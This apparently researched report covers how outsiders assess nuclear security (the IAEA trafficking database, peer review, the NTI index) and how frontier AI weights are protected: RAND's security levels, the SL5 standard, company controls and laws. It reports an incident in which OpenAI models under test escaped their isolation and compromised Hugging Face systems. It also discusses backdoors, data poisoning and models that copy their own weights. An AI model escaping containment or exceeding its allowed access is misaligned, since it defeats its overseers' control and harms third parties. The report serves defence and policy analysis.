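The 8% figure is approximate. Group I includes frauds in which someone offers harmless material as nuclear, so some of the 359 cases involved nothing radioactive. But the fact sheet, quoted in Pashby's *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015* (2026), also lists the intent behind 86.6% of thefts as undetermined. If every case in Group II were trafficking or malicious use, the total share would be 32%. The true share is probably much closer to 8%, because thieves are often after resale or scrap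 value. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) repeats the IAEA's explanation that devices containing radioactive sources can look valuable.

In 2025, 34 states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024. The IAEA attributes the increase to retrospective reporting, so it is not evidence that security got worse. The IAEA (2025) classed three of the 2024 incidents as likely trafficking or malicious use, 21 as undetermined and 123 as unconnected to either. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) measures activity differently, counting 204 online report forms processed between July 2024 and June 2025. That period covers parts of two calendar years, and some forms may have updated older cases.

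### Why most of the material is no use for a bomb

About 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material (uranium, plutonium or thorium), according to the magazine Physics Today. Another 60% involved other radioactive material, such as the caesium in the gauge, and 26% involved contaminated items such as scrap metal. Caesium cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, but a strong source could injure people, or someone could spread it with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb".

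Much nuclear material is no use for a bomb either, because the category includes natural uranium, which contains little uranium-235, and depleted uranium, which contains even less. According to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*, states had reported 290 cases of confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use by the end of 2019, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium.

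According to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, 18 of the 20 thefts reported in 2024 involved industrial radioactive sources in the two least dangerous of five categories.

The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of danger. Smirnov's theft of weapons-usable uranium mattered more than the loss of a thousand gauges, but it would count as only one incident.

### What belongs in other channels

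States report emergencies through a separate IAEA website, which national contacts can use at any hour. A state would need it if the scrapyard melted the gauge and contamination crossed a border. Each state decides which events to report on the website. In the United Kingdom, the *Memorandum of Understanding* between ONR, the nuclear regulator, and other public bodies sets the threshold at Level 2 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events, or at any event that attracts international public interest. Reporting an incident to the database does not release a state from its duties to notify others of an emergency or to account for nuclear material under safeguards.

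Police also have their own channels, including INTERPOL's Geiger database, which collects law enforcement data on radiological and nuclear incidents. Investigators need to exchange suspects' names, which states are supposed to leave out of their ITDB reports.

The ITDB's largest gap is security failures in which no material goes missing. All its specific incident types involve material, real or pretended, so the sabotage of the turbine at Doel-4 would probably not qualify. Most of the 37 security breaches at Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary in 2021/22 probably wouldn't either. They included the theft of a uniform, confidential documents and three "classified" tablets, according to *Security breaches at UK nuclear police reach eight year high*, by the Scottish news outlet The Ferret, which obtained the figures through a freedom of information request. A stolen uniform could help an intruder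 get into a site, and guards in other countries could learn from how it was stolen.

### Who reports and who does not

Confidentiality makes joining less risky for a state, and membership gives it access to other countries' reports. Members keep this access even if they report nothing, which may be one reason so few report. Thirty-six countries did so in 2019 and 34 in 2025. Some of the other 111 members in 2025 may have had nothing to report and others may have withheld incidents, but the public totals don't distinguish between the two.

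The sample is also biased towards states that look hard for problems. A country with radiation detectors at its borders and a conscientious regulator will find more incidents than a careless one, and could look worse if the figures were public by country. The yearly total of reported incidents rose noticeably in 2006 and 2007 because one state changed its reporting practices. It has since fluctuated around 180, but a steady total could hide real changes in security if reporting habits changed at the same time.

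The database also misses thefts that nobody has noticed. Its clearest public finding is that nearly 70% of thefts in the past decade occurred during transport, but thefts in transit are easier to notice. A driver notices a stolen van the same day, while a factory may not notice a missing gauge until its next inventory, and a patient insider may never be caught. Transport is probably still a weak point, but the 70% figure may overstate its share of thefts.

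Compulsory reporting would remove a state's legal excuse for withholding incidents, but other countries would still need a way to discover those it concealed. Compulsory reporting might also drive some states to leave the database. The voluntary arrangement seems reasonable for warning neighbours about a missing radioactive source, since one prompt report can help even if many states report nothing. It is much weaker for measuring how secure the world's nuclear material is, because that depends on knowing about the unreported incidents too.

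### The Litvinenko poisoning

A British case shows how little outsiders can check. In November 2006 Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, died in London after being poisoned with radioactive polonium-210. The case made news worldwide. Twenty years later the journalist Tom Pashby asked the Home Office, the British point of contact, for the reports it had sent to the database since 2015. The Home Office listed eight, including the Litvinenko poisoning, which it dated 2016, ten years after his death.

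Pashby suggests the date may reflect the public inquiry into the death, which published its report in 2016. If the Home Office first reported the case then, the database lacked one of the best-known malicious uses of radioactive material for about ten years. But the Home Office may have reported it in 2006 and updated the entry after the inquiry, as the IAEA asks states to do when they learn more. The database records the date of an incident separately from the date of the report, so IAEA staff could quickly settle the question, though the public cannot.

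The list is also puzzlingly short. ONR's *Missing radioactive capsule in Western Australia and implications for the UK* (2023) counted seven losses, thefts and attempted thefts in transport in two financial years, 2020/21 and 2021/22. If the Home Office had reported all seven, they and the Litvinenko case would fill the list, leaving no room for incidents from the rest of the decade. It more likely left some out. In three of the seven cases, ONR believed that the thieves wanted the vehicles, not the radioactive packages inside. The IAEA's categories include thefts with no intention of trafficking, but the United Kingdom had no duty to report them.

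ONR's *IAEA Incident and Trafficking Database* (2026), a reply to another information request, says the regulator has no record of ever reporting a British incident directly to the database. ONR may still pass incidents to the Home Office, but this adds a step, and the IAEA's guidelines list regulators as likely to learn of ten of the 14 incident types.

### Sharing the lesson without the site

The guidelines suggest several ways to spread lessons more widely. A point of contact could tell companies about thefts and losses of material like their own, or base training exercises on real incidents. Canada distributes reports to two groups. One, made up of police, intelligence and border officers, mostly receives cases that are, or may be, connected with trafficking or malicious use. A smaller group receives every report and looks for lessons and good practices. The smaller group seems worth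 copying, because even a harmless loss can reveal a security weakness that a smuggler could use.

In October 2024, 99 people from 76 states and six international organisations attended the three-yearly meeting of the database's points of contact. They suggested meeting more often and reviewing some of the reporting structures. That review could consider whether the database should cover security failures in which no material goes missing. Nuclear safety provides a partial model, as the IAEA (2024) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency have a joint system for reporting incidents at nuclear fuel facilities.

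For security, a report could leave out the country and the site and wait until the operator had fixed the fault. Advice to check that cameras restart promptly after a power cut would help other operators without revealing the site to an attacker. But if only a few sites use a certain alarm model, naming it might identify them, and without the name, operators could not tell whether their alarms had the same fault. The IAEA could send the name only to the regulators of sites that use the model and give everyone else the general advice. It would need to know which sites those were, and some states might refuse to tell it.

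## How outsiders judge security they are not allowed to see

A government would like to know how many guards protect the plutonium in the country next door, and whether they won their last mock attack. A gang planning a theft would like to know the same things, so the neighbour keeps them secret. Outsiders therefore need another source of assurance, meaning justified confidence that the protection is adequate. They have three main ones:

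| Method | Who judges | What the judge can see | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| National inspection | The country's own regulator | Almost everything, including the threat statement | Whatever the regulator publishes |
| Peer review | Foreign experts invited by the state | What the state chooses to show them | Often little more than that a review took place |
| Public scoring | A research organisation | Laws, treaties and other published information | The full results |

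The regulator is the best-informed judge of a state's security, but a suspicious neighbour would trust it least because it belongs to that state.

### Inspection by the regulator

A regulator can compare a site's security plan with the secret threat statement, check the cameras and watch a mock attack. Foreign reviewers are unlikely to get as much access. But a regulator may be reluctant to report failures that embarrass its own government, or to impose costs on an industry the government wants to expand. Outsiders can't check its inspections, but they can often see who appoints its leaders, who pays for it and whether politicians overrule it.

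In 2025 Holgate warned that presidential orders had jeopardized the NRC's "golden reputation" by attacking its independence. Even if an American plant has the same guards and fences, foreign governments now have less reason to accept the NRC's word that the plant is secure enough.

### The IAEA's advisory missions

The best-known form of peer review is the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which the IAEA has run since 1996. A team usually consists of IAEA staff and specialists from other countries' regulators, operators and research institutes, and stays for about two weeks. It compares the host's laws and practice with the Amended Convention and the Nuclear Security Series, interviews officials and normally visits at least one site. In July 2024, for example, a team went to Japan's Mihama nuclear power plant.

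The host decides which subjects and sites the team reviews and which secrets to share, so the team may never learn how many attackers the design basis threat assumes. It reports its findings confidentially to the host government. The IAEA announces missions in press releases, subject to its confidentiality arrangements with the host, and some hosts also publish a summary or an edited version of the report. A neighbouring country that has only the press release knows that the host invited a review, but not how serious the team's criticism was.

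Confidentiality gives the host a reason to be frank. If every report were public, a government might show the team only its best site, and the experts might soften their findings.

The larger weakness is that the IAEA sends a mission only when a state requests one. According to NTI, the IAEA has carried out more than 100 missions, over half of them since 2011, but only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities requested one in the past five years. Some of the others may have had one shortly before then. But a government with something to hide is probably less likely to invite foreign experts, so the missions give less assurance about the countries that most concern outsiders.

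Capacity would also become a problem if demand grew. The IAEA completed five missions in the year to June 2025. NTI counts 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities. At five missions a year, the IAEA would need ten years to visit each of them once, even if it went nowhere else.

INFCIRC/225 does not currently mention advisory missions. NTI wants the revised text to recommend peer review, but its proposed sentence says only that missions "can provide States with valuable feedback", which a state could accept without ever hosting one. A recommendation that states host a mission periodically would give other governments a basis for asking whether a state had done so, although it might be harder to adopt by consensus.

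### The NTI Nuclear Security Index

Outsiders can score a state's nuclear security from public information without the state's permission. The best-known example is the NTI Nuclear Security Index. NTI has published seven editions since 2012, the latest in September 2026. Its research partner is now called Economist Enterprise.

The first edition dealt only with theft, and NTI added a ranking for sabotage in 2016. According to NTI, the index now has three rankings:

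- Theft: Secure Materials covers the 22 countries with at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material.
- Theft: Support Global Efforts covers 154 countries and areas with less than that or none, since thieves could still hide there or pass through.
- Sabotage: Protect Facilities covers 48 countries and areas with sites such as power and research reactors.

The separate rankings make sense because a country with no plutonium or highly enriched uranium can still have a reactor worth sabotaging. They draw on five categories:

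| Category | What it covers in the main theft ranking |
|---|---|
| Quantities and Sites | How much weapons-usable material there is, whether the stock is growing, the number of civil sites and how often material travels |
| Security and Control Measures | Physical protection, accounting, insiders, armed response, cybersecurity, security culture and transport |
| Global Norms | Treaties, voluntary initiatives and assurances to other countries |
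| Domestic Commitments and Capacity | Laws that carry out the treaties, and an independent regulator |
| Risk Environment | Political stability, corruption, armed conflict and crime |

The sabotage ranking uses the same categories with some different contents, and the ranking for countries without material leaves out the first two.

Researchers collect the evidence from laws, government reports, news coverage and expert interviews. NTI then lets the governments of countries with nuclear material or facilities review the preliminary results, and 26 of 49 did so for the 2023 edition. An international panel, which had 14 members in 2026, advises on the method. Some members work for governments or nuclear organisations in ranked countries, though they take part in a personal capacity.

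### How a requirement becomes a score

Each indicator produces a score, and the overall score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average. In the 2023 framework, NTI lists five requirements that a country needs for full marks on preventing insider threats:

- drug tests, background checks and mental fitness checks for staff with access to nuclear material;
- frequent repeat vetting, ideally every two years or less;
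- a duty to report suspicious behaviour;
- constant surveillance of inner areas, both by a second person and by technology;
- an insider awareness programme for all staff.

Suppose that the five requirements count equally and that the indicator has 5% of the total weight. A country that meets three of them gets 60 for the indicator. If it adopts the other two, the indicator rises by 40 points and the overall score by 40 × 0.05, or 2 points. The real scoring is more detailed, but the gain is realistic. In an example on NTI's website, a country would also gain 2 points by completing the list.

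Another indicator covers voluntary cooperation, such as contributing to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund. NTI lists nine actions, and a state that takes any six gets full marks. One of the nine is taking part in the Incident and Trafficking Database, which a state can join without reporting a theft.

A country also gets credit for hosting an advisory mission every five years and publishing a summary. This is a sensible way to encourage peer review, but a country could get the same credit whether the mission found serious faults or none.

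The weights are a matter of judgement and can change the order considerably. In 2012 the United States tied for 13th out of 32 countries, but it would have come second if not for its large number of nuclear sites, according to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012). The higher rank was a better guide to how strict American rules were, but anyone worried about the total risk of theft had good reason to count the sites.

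### The 2026 results

The latest edition's main finding is that nuclear security has deteriorated sharply in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material. According to NTI (2026), the American score fell further than any country's ever has between editions, mostly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost independence. Russia's score fell mainly because it suspended international cooperation and produced more weapons-usable material.

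The record fall mostly reflects a change in the body that checks American guards, and does not mean that the guards got worse. It is therefore better evidence of how much outsiders can trust American inspections than of how an attack would end.

Progress elsewhere was slow or had stalled, except in 12 countries that NTI describes as a new driving force. Forty-seven countries had still not ratified the Amended Convention. NTI found that, of the 50 countries and areas with nuclear material or facilities, only 26 require employees to report suspicious activity and only 12 require annual cybersecurity assessments.

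The index ranked 32 countries with at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material in its first edition in 2012, and 22 in its latest edition in 2026. This drop is some of the strongest evidence of progress, because a country that has given up its material has none left to steal, whatever its laws say. However, stocks are growing in several of the remaining countries, particularly those that separate plutonium from spent fuel.

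### The break-in at Y-12

The index mostly measures laws, treaties and published commitments, and a country can do well on all of them while its guards perform badly. On 28 July 2012, about six months after the index's first edition appeared, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 site in Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium for its weapons. They cut through the fences, reached the outer wall of the uranium store, painted slogans on it and splashed it with blood.

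The Department of Energy's inspector general later found that guards had responded poorly to the alarms and that important cameras had been out of order. Guards inside the building heard the activists hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance work. The activists never got into the store, but a trained team with explosives might have done so in the same time.

Physics Today's *Scorecard shows wide disparity in the security of world's weapons materials* reported that NTI's index had given the United States 78 points out of 100. NTI could fairly defend the scoring by replying that Y-12 is a military site, while much of the index concerns civil ones. But most American and Russian weapons-usable material is military, so the index includes a great deal of material whose protection NTI can hardly assess.

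A better defence is that one serious lapse at one site doesn't discredit a national score. If every site had an independent 1% chance of a serious lapse each year, a country with 50 sites would have about a 40% chance of at least one lapse that year. NTI was therefore right to lower the American score for having many sites.

The broken cameras are a stronger objection to the index, because a researcher who reads a rule requiring cameras gives it the same score whether or not the cameras work. Good rules probably make such failures less common, but the index cannot show whether a site follows them.

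Two other cases support this. The United Kingdom was the highest-ranked nuclear-armed state in 2012. When NTI launched its 2014 edition, Rohlfing (2014) mentioned that guards at an important British weapons site had missed patrols because they were asleep, which NTI had learned from a news story. In September 2026, four months after the drone strike on the United Arab Emirates' Barakah plant, The National's *UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection* (2026) reported that the country had climbed the rankings. It may well deserve fourth place, but a reader could easily take that rank to mean that the plant is hard to hit.

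The other methods would not necessarily have done better at Y-12. The Department of Energy both owned the site and oversaw its security, so no independent regulator was checking it. When the United States hosted an advisory mission in 2013, the team visited a research reactor in Maryland rather than Y-12.

Testing the index more systematically would be difficult. A researcher could compare scores with known security failures, but, as with the trafficking database, candid countries would look worse than secretive ones. A fair comparison would need the results of mock attacks in many countries, and governments keep those results secret.

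NTI has moved some way towards measuring performance. The 2026 edition gives extra credit to countries that require regular tests of security plans and systems, though the credit is still for having the requirement. NTI's summary reports that 33 countries "conduct" joint exercises between site guards and outside responders, but then treats the figure as the number of countries that require them. The two numbers could differ, because a country may hold such exercises without a published rule, or have a rule that nobody follows.

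### What a ranked government could object to

A government with a low score might complain that the index penalizes secrecy. If its rules on vetting guards are classified, a researcher may find nothing and give it no credit. The review of preliminary results partly addresses this, because officials can point out evidence that the researchers missed. NTI also argues that states can publish regulations without endangering a site. The argument is convincing for a rule requiring background checks on guards, but less so for a rule describing particular equipment.

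The Risk Environment category raises a different problem, since a nuclear regulator can do little about corruption or a war near its reactors. NTI includes these factors because they affect whether a country can protect its sites. For example, a bribed official can make a good rule ineffective. The overall score is therefore best read as an estimate of national conditions. The scores for individual categories are more useful for judging the regulator.

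Some indicators also reflect policies that NTI favours. The 2026 edition added several on the nuclear fuel cycle, including whether a country reprocesses spent fuel or sends it abroad for reprocessing. NTI has a strong argument for counting reprocessing in the theft ranking, because reprocessing separates plutonium that a thief could use. The argument for counting exports in the sabotage ranking is weaker, because sending spent fuel abroad adds transport risks but also leaves less radioactive material at home for a saboteur to disperse.

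NTI's independence is also open to question. According to its *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026), NTI released the 2026 edition jointly with a British government department, although the United Kingdom is one of the countries it ranks. The joint launch is not evidence that British officials influenced the scores, and NTI publishes enough of its data for others to check them. But a lower-ranked government could easily use the launch as an excuse to dismiss the result, and NTI could have avoided this by launching the edition alone.

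### The Hiroshima Report

NTI calls its index the only independent, transparent assessment of global nuclear security conditions. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) covers some of the same ground. The Japan Institute of International Affairs prepares it with a committee of mostly academic researchers, and outside experts comment on the draft. The report surveys 34 countries on disarmament, non-proliferation and nuclear security, with 18 of its 78 evaluation items covering nuclear security.

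The report uses points where NTI uses weighted averages. On one disarmament item, for example, a country gets 3 points if it has adopted a certain policy, 2 if it has adopted a similar policy or intends to adopt this one, and 0 otherwise. It loses 2 points for actions that violate the commitment and 1 for words or actions that cast doubt on it. Such deductions would be useful in nuclear security because a country that earned credit for making a promise could lose credit for breaking it.

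On security, the report examines factors such as treaty membership, use of INFCIRC/225, stocks of weapons-usable material and acceptance of review missions. NTI relies on much of the same evidence, so high marks from both would help check for clerical errors and odd weightings but add little confidence that a country's guards could stop a theft.

### Publishing results without the details

States could close part of this gap by publishing more about performance. NTI suggests that regulators and operators include judgements of security performance in their annual reports, and that states publicly review significant incidents and the repairs that followed, without details that would reveal a site's weaknesses. A regulator might report, for instance, that guards lost two of last year's 20 mock attacks and that both sites have since corrected the faults. The NRC already gives Congress an unclassified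 annual report with such totals.

National totals hide the results of individual sites only if they cover enough sites. Slovenia has one nuclear power plant, so its national total for power plants would be a report on that plant. The regulator could delay publication until the operator had fixed any faults, or combine several years of results.

A regulator could also improve its totals by making the mock attacks easier, and the public could not tell. Experts on an advisory mission could watch one of the exercises and issue a brief public statement on whether it was a realistic test, without describing the scenario. The host would have to let them see more than it might like, but other governments would learn how realistic the exercise was, which they cannot learn now from press releases or rankings.

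## How frontier model weights and AI research are protected now

The companies that build frontier models choose most of their own security measures. Researchers and engineers have published detailed advice on which measures to use, and laws in California and the European Union require companies to describe the measures they take. But neither law sets a common minimum level of protection.

### What needs guarding

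The weights are the most obvious target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also lists the research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into a model and the answers it produces. An attacker could plant harmful examples in the data, or collect enough answers to train an imitation (distillation).

According to a follow-up report by RAND, training methods and unpublished results are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. A large model's weights may fill terabytes of storage, but a researcher can remember a technique that halves the cost of training and explain it to a new employer in minutes. RAND identifies 44 ways to steal such insights.

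Companies also hold information that would help an attacker reach or misuse a model. Evaluation findings can show which dangerous tasks a model performs well and how users get around its safeguards. Security plans show who has access to the weights and what would stop an intruder.

Some attackers would rather alter a model than steal it. *AI Integrity* (2026) covers backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, and secret loyalties, which make a model covertly serve someone's interests. A company could keep its weights secret and still release a model that an employee had tampered with.

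### RAND's five Security Levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from the 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. They identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights, such as stolen passwords, bribed employees and tampered hardware. They then estimated how feasible each one would be for five classes of attacker, and described a Security Level to match each class:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Main measures added |
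|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic access controls and software updates |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encryption, staff training and other standard industry practice |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, an insider threat programme |
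| 4 | Leading state agencies in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Stronger isolation, and hardware that protects the weights while the model runs |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, specialised hardware |

A system at Levels 1 to 4 should probably stop the attackers listed in its row of RAND's table, but RAND claims only that a Level 5 system could plausibly do so. The table includes details that a government would keep secret in a design basis threat, such as the number of attackers. Publishing them does little harm, because they do not show what any particular company is prepared for.

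Weights need protection in at least five settings, according to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet and installation on a customer's own premises. Locked storage is little help if an intruder can copy the weights from a server that handles customer requests. Excellent encryption also cannot make up for poor vetting, because it does not stop an employee who has permission to decrypt the weights.

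The level a company needs depends on how much harm a stolen model could do, and companies have judged this for themselves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, recommended security roughly equal to Level 2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks, and to Level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

### The Level 5 standard

In March 2026 the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, published a preliminary draft of a standard for the highest level. The 4 June version has 43 controls in ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply chains. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the original controls and adds instructions for a particular use, so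 a company that already follows the catalogue can see what Level 5 would add.

The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

Under the design, a company would develop and train its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Their weights would stay in "weight enclaves", more isolated parts of this network, each inside a single facility. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there. AI models could still write and run research experiments, but in confined environments outside the enclaves.

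The enclaves would also have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes. If the hardware allowed only one megabit per second, the same copy would take about 185 days, which would give staff much longer to notice. The limit would work even if the attacker had defeated every password and software defense.

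It also hinders the company's work. The company would have to use encrypted physical media for larger transfers between enclaves, which could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues leave open both this question and whether any encrypted long-distance connection can withstand the most capable states.

The rooms would follow American rules for handling intelligence secrets, with shielding to stop equipment from leaking information through radio signals. No wireless devices would be allowed. Responders would have to answer an alarm within five minutes where sensitive material is accessible outside a secure container.

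Current equipment does not meet the draft's standards. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for some of their memory protection, and commercial chip makers generally do not design chips to resist physical attacks. AI companies would have to persuade chip makers to change a chip before its design is final. Nobody has a reliable way to find malicious examples in training data, so the draft calls for isolating and screening outside data and funding more research.

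Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole text. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice at frontier companies does not reach Level 5. According to MATS, a research training programme, the task force is now building mock Level 5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies.

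The timetable may be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly thinking of a company close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right, a company could need Level 5 before it has the buildings and chips that Level 5 requires.

### One control, step by step

The control on dual authorization, AC-3(2), shows how the overlay works. NIST's one-sentence text requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for certain commands or actions, and leaves a blank for the organisation to specify them. The Level 5 guidance advises companies to concentrate on operations involving the most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one of the two people authorizing an operation must be a custodian, someone with the highest level of vetting.

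Suppose a researcher needs a copy of a model in a second enclave. Copying weights is on the company's list of actions that need two approvals, so the researcher's own permission is not enough. A custodian and a second authorized person each check the reason and the destination, and the system makes the copy only if both approve.

The guidance calls for technical enforcement, because a signature on a form would not stop someone who already has the key. One method is to split the key. The system picks a random number A, as long as the key K, and calculates B = K ⊕ A. The operation ⊕ compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. One person holds A and another holds B, and they can recover the key together by calculating A ⊕ B. Either number alone reveals nothing about the key, because each possible key matches exactly one value of the missing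 number, and all those values are equally likely.

Splitting the key protects it only while the two numbers are apart. If the holders combine them on an ordinary computer, malicious software there can copy the key, so they should combine them inside a protected device. Losing one of the numbers could also lock everyone out of the weights, so the company needs backups and has to guard those too.

Like the two-person rule at nuclear sites, dual authorization fails if both people conspire, so NIST suggests rotating the duty. It also warns that waiting for a second person may be dangerous in an emergency. Outsiders can read the control in full, but the company does not have to publish its list of commands or the names of custodians they might try to bribe.

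### What the companies claim

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of its most capable models, including two-person authorization and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic intended them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop a sophisticated state that specifically targeted the company.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The main reasons were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay.

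The six-week delay is better evidence than a promise because it set the company back. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a company's lead. But when he describes the delay, Amodei does not explain which security measures were missing or how Anthropic will decide that its measures are good enough.

OpenAI's latest measures followed an incident in July 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards for the tests, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

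OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes protection during research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. OpenAI had learned from an incident in July that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

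These measures are mainly meant to keep a model from getting out, but some also make theft harder. A spy's software would have trouble sending weights over the internet from an offline computer. The halt order is less useful against a thief because it would not recover stolen weights.

A company's own account can also omit what led to an incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had raised concerns with executives months before the July incident. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep the model releases on schedule. Independent researchers found several further security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed. OpenAI now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports.

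### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum standard for this security, so a company with a modest framework could comply more easily than one with an ambitious one.

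SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model and secretly use it for years without the theft meeting that part of the definition.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Signatories set a security goal that names the types of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders, and then choose measures to meet it. The code lists some measures, such as encrypting weights, limiting who can access them and having outsiders test the defences, but a company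 may use others that achieve the same result. A company does not have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

Signatories to the code should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. This applies even before anyone has used a stolen model to cause harm, when a warning would be most useful. The European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law since August 2026.

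Other governments have begun to follow. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI 2026), published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets both the Californian and the European rules. It is separate from the company's older safety policy, which OpenAI uses for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

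OpenAI and Amodei now want more regulation. OpenAI asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, and has also promised to work with other companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support. *AI Integrity* recommends that NIST write voluntary security standards for frontier developers, with protection against tampering by state agencies. A company may more readily accept a standard it helped write, but it also has a reason to keep the requirements close to what it already does.

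### Vetting staff

The leading companies publish little about how they vet employees. The EU code lists background checks as one measure for people who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain such access. The Level 5 standard is more specific, but it describes what companies should do rather than what they do now.

It assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the disclosure form that the US government uses for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. Staff at level 3 and above report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at levels 4 and 5 also give notice of travel, and those at level 5 accept restrictions after they leave the company. Only level 5 staff could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorized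 people would have to be there at all times.

The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Because these intervals differ little, most of the extra protection at higher levels has to come from interviews, closer monitoring and dual authorization.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting may not be enough for Level 5. A company cannot search intelligence files to find out whether a foreign agency has approached an applicant. They suggest companies might need classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement with the government, or new laws. Each would give the government more influence over whom a company can hire, including the foreign researchers the field depends on.

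AI models are a newer kind of insider. The draft notes that a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy its own weights to another computer, but it leaves measures designed specifically for this to a later version. Many defences against human insiders, such as an enclave's bandwidth limit, also apply to models, but background checks cannot show whether a model is trustworthy.

### Sharing incidents between developers

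Developers tell each other about some incidents through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They share it confidentially, so outsiders cannot tell how often a company warns its competitors or how much it withholds.

The reports required by law do not fill this gap, because they go to governments. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. A yearly summary can show that thefts are becoming more common, but another developer with the same weakness would need to know about a theft within days.

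Some details of the Hugging Face incident became public, so other developers could learn that isolation sometimes fails. But the incident involved a second company, which had its own reasons to investigate. If a model or an intruder had stayed inside OpenAI's network, fewer people would have known. A developer that finds such a problem has to weigh how much disclosing it would help others against the risk of lawsuits, embarrassment and an attacker using the information first.

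### How the threat has moved

RAND's scale assumes that more capable attacks need more people and money. In his 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warned that AI models would increasingly help attackers who have fewer resources. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggest that this is happening quickly.

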